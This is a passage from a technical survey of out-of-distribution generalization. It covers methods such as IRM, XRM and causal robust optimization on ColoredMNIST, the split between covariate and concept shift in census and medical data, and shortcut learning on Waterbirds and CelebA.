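The method adds a penalty based on a statistical test for change. For each new example, the test measures the distance, in the network's feature space, to the nearest other example seen so far with the same label. It then ranks this distance among those for earlier examples. If the features for each label keep the same distribution throughout the stream, the ranks are uniformly random. If the ranks are not uniformly random, a running score, modelled on the capital of a gambler who bets against randomness, tends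 to grow.

Training minimizes the classification loss and this score together. Features that encode colour raise the score in the second half of the stream, because 40% of the images with label 1 are green there, compared with 10% in the first half. The network can lower the score by dropping colour from its features.

In Majumdar's experiment, this method had about the same test accuracy as IRM, although only IRM was given the location of the change, while ERM's accuracy fell sharply. However, the setting is easier than the original in two ways. The colour-flip rate changes by 0.3 instead of 0.1, and its average is 0.25, the same as the label-flip rate. Colour and digit are therefore equally good predictors in the pooled data, so a classifier loses no training accuracy by ignoring colour, whereas in the original it would. Since colour is not more predictive here, ERM must fail because colour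 is easier to learn.

An ordered stream can also represent gradual change, which has no natural boundary between environments. Majumdar tested this case on a two-number version of the problem, in which the flip rate of the spurious feature rises steadily from 0 to 0.3 during training and is 0.9 at test time. The method's accuracy came close to the 75% ceiling.

The penalty enforces the separation criterion from Federici and colleagues' experiments, so it would penalize both the digit and the colour in a stream where the mix of digits changed. Majumdar lists such cases, where a stable prediction rule exists but stable features do not, as a limit of the method. The method can also fail if the test for change is too weak or the new environment changes something that never varied during training.

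### Environments inferred from mistakes

If data from different environments have been shuffled together, a learner can try to reconstruct useful environments from the images and labels alone. The usual approach is to train a classifier that relies on the spurious feature, then separate the images it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, do this with two networks. Their method, cross-risk minimization (XRM), works as follows:

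1. Divide the training images at random into two halves and train one network on each half.
2. During training, have each network predict the labels of the images in the other half. If a prediction is wrong, replace the image's label with the prediction, with a probability that grows with the network's confidence c. For two classes, this probability is 2c − 1, so a wrong prediction made with 85% confidence replaces the label 70% of the time.
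3. After training, compare both networks' predictions with the original labels. Images that either network gets wrong form one environment, and the rest form the other.

Each network predicts labels for the half of the images it was not trained on, because it can memorize its training images and make no mistakes on them. Replacing labels makes the networks rely more on colour, since many images that contradict the colour rule receive labels that agree with it.

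If both networks learn to follow colour perfectly, the two inferred environments have p = 0 and p = 1. The colour rule is 100% accurate in one and 0% in the other, while the digit rule is 75% accurate in both, so GroupDRO should learn the digit rule. The original environments don't favour the digit rule, because the colour rule is more accurate in both. In Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on ColoredMNIST was 10.2% with the original environments and 69.5% with those XRM inferred.

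This works only if the networks learn the feature that the final classifier should ignore. If they learned the digit instead, their mistakes would mostly be images with flipped labels, and a classifier trained with GroupDRO would learn to ignore the digit. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with four versions of ColoredMNIST. In each, either the digit or the colour has a stable relationship with the label, and the other feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time at test time.

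| Stable feature | Digit agrees with label in pooled training data | Colour agrees with label in pooled training data | ERM test accuracy | XRM with GroupDRO test accuracy | Ideal rule using the stable feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit (original) | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Digit | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |

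The first two versions have the same pooled training distribution, and so do the last two, so a method that uses only pooled data cannot distinguish the versions within either pair. XRM did well when the digit was the stable feature and badly when colour was.

The last row is also good evidence that networks tend to rely on easy features. The digit is the better predictor in training, so an ideal ERM classifier would use it and score 10% on the test set. The actual network scored 75%, which is the score it would get by using colour.

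Clustering can produce a similar split. In *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments*, Le, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025) trained an ERM network on the pooled ColoredMNIST data and grouped its internal features into eight clusters. Almost every cluster contained images of only one colour, so the images with the less common label in such a cluster are the ones that contradict the usual link between colour and label.

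Le and colleagues put only these images in the first environment. The second environment has the same images plus an equal number with the more common label, so the colour-flip rates are close to 1 and 0.5. IRM trained on these environments scored 68.0% at p = 0.9, similar to the 66.9% from the 2019 experiment with the original environments.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* assigns images to environments so as to maximize the IRM penalty of a reference classifier, and reports 68.4% accuracy. The method needs this classifier to rely heavily on the spurious feature, which in practice means stopping ERM training early. Le and colleagues avoid this requirement, but their clusters must still follow colour rather than shape.

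*Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (Bao, Chang and Barzilay, 2022) explains why refining these methods cannot remove the ambiguity. If the task were to predict an image's colour, digit shape would be the spurious feature, and a method that always discards colour would fail.

When a task has no environment labels, one method uses a related task that does. A classifier trained in one environment of the related task makes mistakes in another. Among images with the same label, those it misclassifies tend to differ from the others in the unstable feature, such as colour. A second network learns features that capture this difference, and the method uses them to divide the new task's images into groups for GroupDRO. On a coloured-digit dataset, this performed as well as a model with direct access to the unstable feature. Reusing the features of a colour-invariant classifier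 from the related task gave less than 50% accuracy, because those features still contained colour information that the new classifier could use.

### A known causal graph

A causal graph can specify what may change in a new environment before anyone has collected data there. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, use the causal graph of ColoredMNIST described earlier, in which only the mechanism that sets the colour may differ between environments. The training data then determine everything about the new environment except the probability that an image with label 0 is red and the probability that an image with label 1 is red.

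For any given classifier, an algorithm searches for the values of these two numbers that produce the most errors. The researchers trained three classifiers on data with p = 0.1 and 0.2 and found their worst-case risks, here the highest possible error rates:

| Classifier | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|
| ERM | about 0.95 |
| GroupDRO | about 0.90 |
| IRM | about 0.65 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 |
| Trained on greyscale images | 0.25 |

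In the worst case, all three are less accurate than guessing. IRM can still score better than ERM in ordinary tests, because a test score comes from one environment, which may not be the one that determines the worst-case risk. For a classifier that relies on colour, the worst environment has p = 1, where colour never agrees with the label.

If t is again the fraction of images with conflicting colour and digit on which a classifier follows the colour, its error rate at p = 1 is 0.25 + 0.75t. IRM's risk of 0.65 then corresponds to t = 0.53, and ERM's risk of 0.95 to t = 0.93. At p = 0.9, IRM would be about 40% accurate and ERM about 14%. At p = 0.5, they would be about 62% and 52% accurate. IRM would be more accurate than ERM in every environment with p above 0.25, but still less accurate than random guessing at p = 1.

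The difference between p = 0.9 and p = 1 can't fully explain the gap between this result and the 66.9% that IRM scored in 2019. The 2019 network lost only 3.9 points between training and test, so it would still have been about 66% accurate at p = 1, an error rate of 0.34. The IRM network in the later study evidently relied on colour much more. Different training settings are a likely reason, since the 2019 settings were chosen using test data.

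Jalaldoust and colleagues also use the graph for training. Their algorithm, causal robust optimization, repeatedly finds the worst environment for the current classifier, generates data from it, and retrains the classifier to do well on all the environments generated so far. On ColoredMNIST, the first generated environment linked green almost perfectly with label 1, and the retrained classifier learned that rule. The next environment linked red with label 1. After retraining on both, the classifier used the digit, and its worst-case risk was about 0.25, the best possible. The researchers caution that this result is not directly comparable with those for ERM, GroupDRO and IRM, which had no access to the graph. A graph that allows the link between colour and label to change in any way already implies that a classifier should ignore colour to minimize its worst-case risk.

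A graph can also show that an effect of the label is safe to use. In one of the paper's simulations, a rule based only on the label's causes has a 20% error rate in every environment. Another feature is an effect of the label through a mechanism that is the same in every environment, like the symptoms in the earlier medical example. A rule based on that feature has an error rate of 3% to 5%, and causal robust optimization selected that rule.

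## Changes in P(Y|X) in real data

The construction of ColoredMNIST specifies P(Y|X) in every environment. For hospital scans or census records, researchers have to estimate it from samples, and often they know only that a model is less accurate in a new environment. This drop can have several causes, only some of which resemble the shift in ColoredMNIST.

### Splitting a fall in accuracy

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a model's loss of accuracy into parts due to P(X) and a part due to P(Y|X). Their method compares the two environments on inputs that both contain. If an input has frequency p(x) in training and q(x) in the test, its weight in this shared distribution is proportional to

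p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The weight is large only for inputs that are common in both environments. The method then goes from the training error to the test error in three steps:

1. Replace the training inputs with the shared inputs, but keep the training P(Y|X).
2. Keep the shared inputs, but switch to the test P(Y|X).
3. Replace the shared inputs with the test inputs.

The first and third steps measure the effect of P(X), and the second measures the effect of P(Y|X).

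We can do this exactly for the colour rule on ColoredMNIST when the colour-flip rate p goes from 0.1 to 0.9. In both versions below, digit and colour agree in half of the images in the shared distribution.

| Error of the colour rule | Noisy labels (η = 0.25) | Clean labels (η = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment | 10% | 10% |
| Shared inputs, training P(Y\|X) | 14.3% | 50% |
| Shared inputs, test P(Y\|X) | 85.7% | 50% |
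| Test environment | 90% | 90% |

The rule's error rises by 80 points in both versions. The change in P(Y|X) accounts for 71 of those points with noisy labels and none with clean labels. With clean labels, the rule fails only because images whose colour contradicts their digit go from 10% of the data to 90%.

With real data, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which environment an input came from. They give more weight to training examples that look as if they came from the test environment, and less to those that don't. This method needs some labelled test data, but less than training a new model would.

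One test of the method used census data to predict whether a person has a job. A model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Education, which affects employment and differs between the two states, had been deliberately left out, and the method attributed much of the loss in accuracy to a change in P(Y|X). Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, and the method correctly attributed the loss to P(X). Reweighting the same data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. Separating the two kinds of shift can therefore help a developer decide whether to reweight old data or look for a missing variable.

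How much of the drop in accuracy comes from a change in P(Y|X) depends on what counts as the input. If we described each clean-label digit only by its colour, the whole 80-point drop would come from a change in P(Y|colour), because half the images are red in both environments. Cai and colleagues found a similar effect in satellite images. They compared an ERM network with one trained by DANN, a method that makes the features of training and test images hard to tell apart. DANN reduced the loss due to a change in the distribution of features but increased the loss due to a change in P(Y|features). Its test accuracy was no better than ERM's.

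### When environments do not overlap

If two hospitals' images look completely different, there are no shared inputs on which to compare P(Y|X) directly. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) shows how this limits what researchers can detect. It estimates the same conditional mutual information that Federici and colleagues used, by training two classifiers to predict which dataset an example came from. One classifier receives only the input, while the other also receives the label, and the improvement from adding the label measures the concept shift.

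For two datasets of equal size, this measure can be at most

ln 2 − I(Z; X)

where Z is the dataset and I(Z; X) is how much the input alone reveals about it. In ColoredMNIST, the inputs with p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 are hard to tell apart. I(Z; X) is 0.08 nats, which leaves room for a concept shift of up to 0.61. If a scanner leaves an obvious mark on every image, I(Z; X) is ln 2 and the measured concept shift is zero, whatever the true relationship between image and disease. Oda therefore treats a small value as inconclusive when the inputs are easy to separate.

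Other measures can give false alarms in this situation. One common approach is to train a model on each dataset and test it on the other. In one of Oda's simulations, P(Y|X) stayed the same while the inputs moved apart, yet the resulting score rose from 0.001 to 0.346. The models made errors on unfamiliar inputs, and those errors looked like a change in the labelling rule.

Chen and Xia combine their measure, which compares the labels of neighbouring inputs, with a measure of covariate shift to estimate an upper bound on the test error. The bound rose and fell with the actual error on ColoredMNIST, but it was looser on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings and drawings. They also examined a contest to predict the heat stability of enzymes, and attributed the models' failure on new enzyme families mainly to changes in P(Y|X).

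Their measure can overestimate concept shift. It compares inputs that are close but not identical, so a rule that changes sharply between them can look like concept shift. Label noise also inflates the estimate. If we matched images from two samples of the same ColoredMNIST environment by digit alone, the pairs would have different labels 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the time, even though P(Y|X) is the same in both samples.

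Covariate shift and concept shift are easier to separate in theory than in real image data. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) points out that they almost always occur together, because noise in an image often also makes its class more ambiguous.

### Census and traffic records

Tabular data is easier to study because it has fewer variables and its environments often overlap. Liu, Wang and colleagues used the method from Cai and colleagues to build the WhyShift benchmark in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. WhyShift has five datasets from the US census and traffic records, with tasks such as predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 or whether a taxi ride lasts over 30 minutes. The environments are mostly states or cities.

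For each pair of environments, the researchers trained XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, in one and measured how much accuracy it lost in the other. They report 169 pairs with a loss of more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of these, P(Y|X) accounted for over half the loss. (The paper's introduction gives 80%.) The researchers also selected seven pairs to represent different kinds of shift:

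| Task and environments | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride length, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
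| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% |

Concept shift is common in these data, at least where models lose a lot of accuracy. The 87.2% figure doesn't cover pairs with small losses. The researchers also checked five older comparisons between demographic groups and found that models trained on the largest group did almost as well on the smallest group as models trained on the smallest group itself.

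Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most of the concept shift. In the income task, the change in P(Y|X) between California and Puerto Rico was largest for college-educated people in fields such as business and education. They guessed that command of English mattered, and adding it to the data reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding the same variable made no significant difference between California and South Dakota.

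A learner can succeed on ColoredMNIST by dropping colour, because another feature has a stable relationship to the label. In the income data, however, the missing variable was not among the inputs, and dropping other variables could not replace it. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) notes that when some causes of the label are unobserved, the label's effects and other features correlated with it may carry some of the missing information. Methods that discard these features therefore often do worse than ERM as long as the correlations stay stable.

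WhyShift tested 22 algorithms, including GroupDRO and other methods that minimize a worst-case risk, but not IRM. None was consistently best, and the ranking changed from one pair to the next. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) later expanded the study in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, whose 2025 revision covers eight datasets and 172 pairs. They again found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind of shift, and that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones.

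Information about the new environment was more useful. In the Puerto Rico task, using data from Puerto Rico to choose settings substantially improved both the tree-based and the worst-case methods. Adding 250 labelled examples from the group where P(Y|X) had changed most also helped more than adding 250 chosen at random.

### Medical images

*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) studied networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs. Developers had often taken the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another. The networks were almost perfect on new images from the same collections, but much worse on images from other hospitals. Maps of which pixels influenced the predictions showed that the networks relied partly on text markers and the edges of the images, which differ between collections.

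Here the way the data were assembled linked each image's source to its label, much as in the selection-based version of ColoredMNIST. Concept shift is possible because an infected person's lungs can look normal on a radiograph. In the training data, the source shows whether such a normal-looking image came from an infected person. In a hospital that contributes both positive and negative images, it doesn't, so the same image can have a different probability of coming from someone with COVID-19. However, a new hospital's images may resemble neither training collection, and then the training data don't determine P(Y|X) for them. We can't tell from the accuracy figures alone how much of the failure comes from concept shift and how much from images unlike the training data.

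Comparing the two collections as environments would not have helped, because every image in a collection had the same label. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) describes this as a common problem when researchers combine data from several hospitals. Most methods for removing shortcuts need some training examples that contradict the shortcut, and such data may not contain any.

Images of collapsed lungs are a closer match to ColoredMNIST. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study in which a model learned to use chest tubes as a sign of the condition. Doctors insert these tubes after diagnosis, so the tube is an effect of the label, as colour is in ColoredMNIST. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the collapsed lungs in the training data have a tube and no healthy lungs do. If the lung's appearance alone gives a 50%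 chance of collapse, an image without a tube has a 17% chance of showing a collapsed lung. In an emergency room, where nobody has been treated yet, the chance for the same image is 50%. The model is therefore most likely to miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

The Camelyon17 dataset shows a different problem. The task is to detect tumours in small image patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, which differ mainly in how they stain and scan the tissue. In the version from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data and a fifth the test data.

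| Method | New patches from training hospitals | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2% | 70.3% ± 6.4 |
| IRM | 91.6% | 64.2% ± 8.1 |

(The ranges are standard deviations over ten runs.)

IRM shows no advantage here, and its lower average could partly be chance. We would expect this if staining differences cause mostly covariate shift, because IRM and ERM then have the same target. Some concept shift is still possible because the patches are small, as in the earlier example of pale and dark cells. Networks with the same accuracy on the training hospitals also vary widely in accuracy on new ones, so ordinary validation is a poor way to choose between them.

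*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) supports a similar conclusion by adding artificial spurious correlations to clinical data. Methods designed to generalize to new environments beat ERM significantly only when the correlation was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and scored below chance after it reversed. Even then, these methods did much worse than a model trained without the artificial correlation.

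### Why networks fail without concept shift

Waterbirds and CelebA, two popular image datasets, contain strong spurious correlations but probably little concept shift. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) introduced both as tests in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, so that 95% of the training images show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

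*Spawrious* (2023) points out that neither dataset has a separate test environment. Researchers instead divide the test images into four groups, such as waterbirds on land, and report accuracy on the worst one. This estimates the model's accuracy in an environment made up entirely of that group.

A clear picture of a gull shows a waterbird on any background, so changing the mix of groups in Waterbirds should hardly affect P(Y|X). The effect is less certain in CelebA, where annotators may disagree about whether light brown hair is blond. In the original experiments, ERM networks still did poorly on the worst group in both datasets. Their accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group for Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% for CelebA.

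*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains how this can happen. It studies tasks where the stable features fully determine the label and have the same distribution in training and test. An ideal learner would have no reason to use the spurious feature, but the paper identifies two reasons why models trained in the ordinary way still use it.

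The first concerns which solution training finds when several fit the data. Gradient descent tends to find classifiers with small weights. Separating images by shape alone requires larger weights as the number of images grows, because a larger set contains more unusual cases. A classifier that uses the background can get most images right with small weights and use shape only for the exceptions, which in Waterbirds are 240 of the 4,795 training images. This classifier fits every training image, but it learns about shape largely from those few exceptions and may fail on new ones. Nagarajan and colleagues call this geometric skew.

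The second reason, which they call statistical skew, is that gradient descent takes a very long time to stop using a spurious feature. Consider a classifier with a weight a on shape, which always matches the label, and a weight b on background, which matches it 95% of the time. With an exponential loss, the average loss is

0.95 · e^−(a+b) + 0.05 · e^−(a−b)

For any fixed a, the loss is lowest when b = ½ ln(0.95/0.05) = 1.47. A larger a always reduces the loss, so a keeps growing, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. The background therefore becomes less important relative to shape, but halving its relative weight requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

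If training stops when a is 5, the classifier gets every training image right. But if a new bird on the wrong background is partly hidden, and its shape signal falls below 29% of its usual strength, the background outweighs the shape. More training, or more pictures of birds on unusual backgrounds, would help.

A model can also improve on the worst group without losing much accuracy elsewhere, because one rule can be right for all four groups. With strong regularization, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by at most about 1.3 points from the ERM figures above. On the original ColoredMNIST, by contrast, switching from the colour rule to the digit rule lowers training accuracy by 10 points.

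### Do benchmarks contain harmful correlations?

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also more accurate on the new one. If spurious correlations seriously harmed accuracy on the new distribution, we might expect the opposite. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these benchmarks cannot test for this harm. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the positive relationship disappears when those conditions hold. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes suitable tests as those where the spurious correlation reverses or becomes much less informative.

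Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then checked leading benchmarks, including datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Most still showed the positive relationship, so ERM's good results on them are weak evidence that it can handle harmful correlations. The researchers suggest finding better tests by looking for natural events that change a correlation, such as a pandemic.

The positive relationship does not prove that a dataset is free of damaging shortcuts, however. On the original ColoredMNIST, relying more on colour raises validation accuracy and lowers test accuracy. With clean labels, a network that follows colour in a fraction t of the images where colour and digit disagree, and the digit in the rest, has these accuracies:

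validation: 100% − 15t points

test: 100% − 90t points

Now validation and test accuracy both fall as the network relies more on colour. A network with t = 0.5 loses 45 points in the test, but the network with the highest validation accuracy also has the highest test accuracy. This fits the experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, who found a negative relationship between the two accuracies only when labels were noisy. A positive relationship across a benchmark is therefore better evidence against a forced trade-off between environments than against shortcut learning.

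Averages can also hide a trade-off that affects only some images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for subsets on which models with higher training-distribution accuracy did worse. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test images. Because the search favours images that fit this pattern, its results cannot show how common harmful correlations are in general. But the subsets had recognizable themes, which would be surprising if the search had only picked out random errors.

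### What pretrained models can change

Large pretrained models can recognize animals and objects in many settings, which should help most with failures like those on Waterbirds, where the image contains the answer. They cannot remove uncertainty when the answer isn't in the input. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, an ordinary classifier using CLIP's features did no better on ColoredMNIST than the small network from 2019. Better features do not reveal which labels were flipped, and colour remains the best predictor of the label in the training data.

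For tabular data, a language model may be able to supply some of the missing context. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses language models to turn census records into numerical features that reflect what each variable means. Developers can also add text about the state or region, which may partly make up for unrecorded variables. The experiments cover 7,650 pairs of environments. The method still adapts the model to the new environment, because when P(Y|X) changes, the original data may contain little information about the new relationship.
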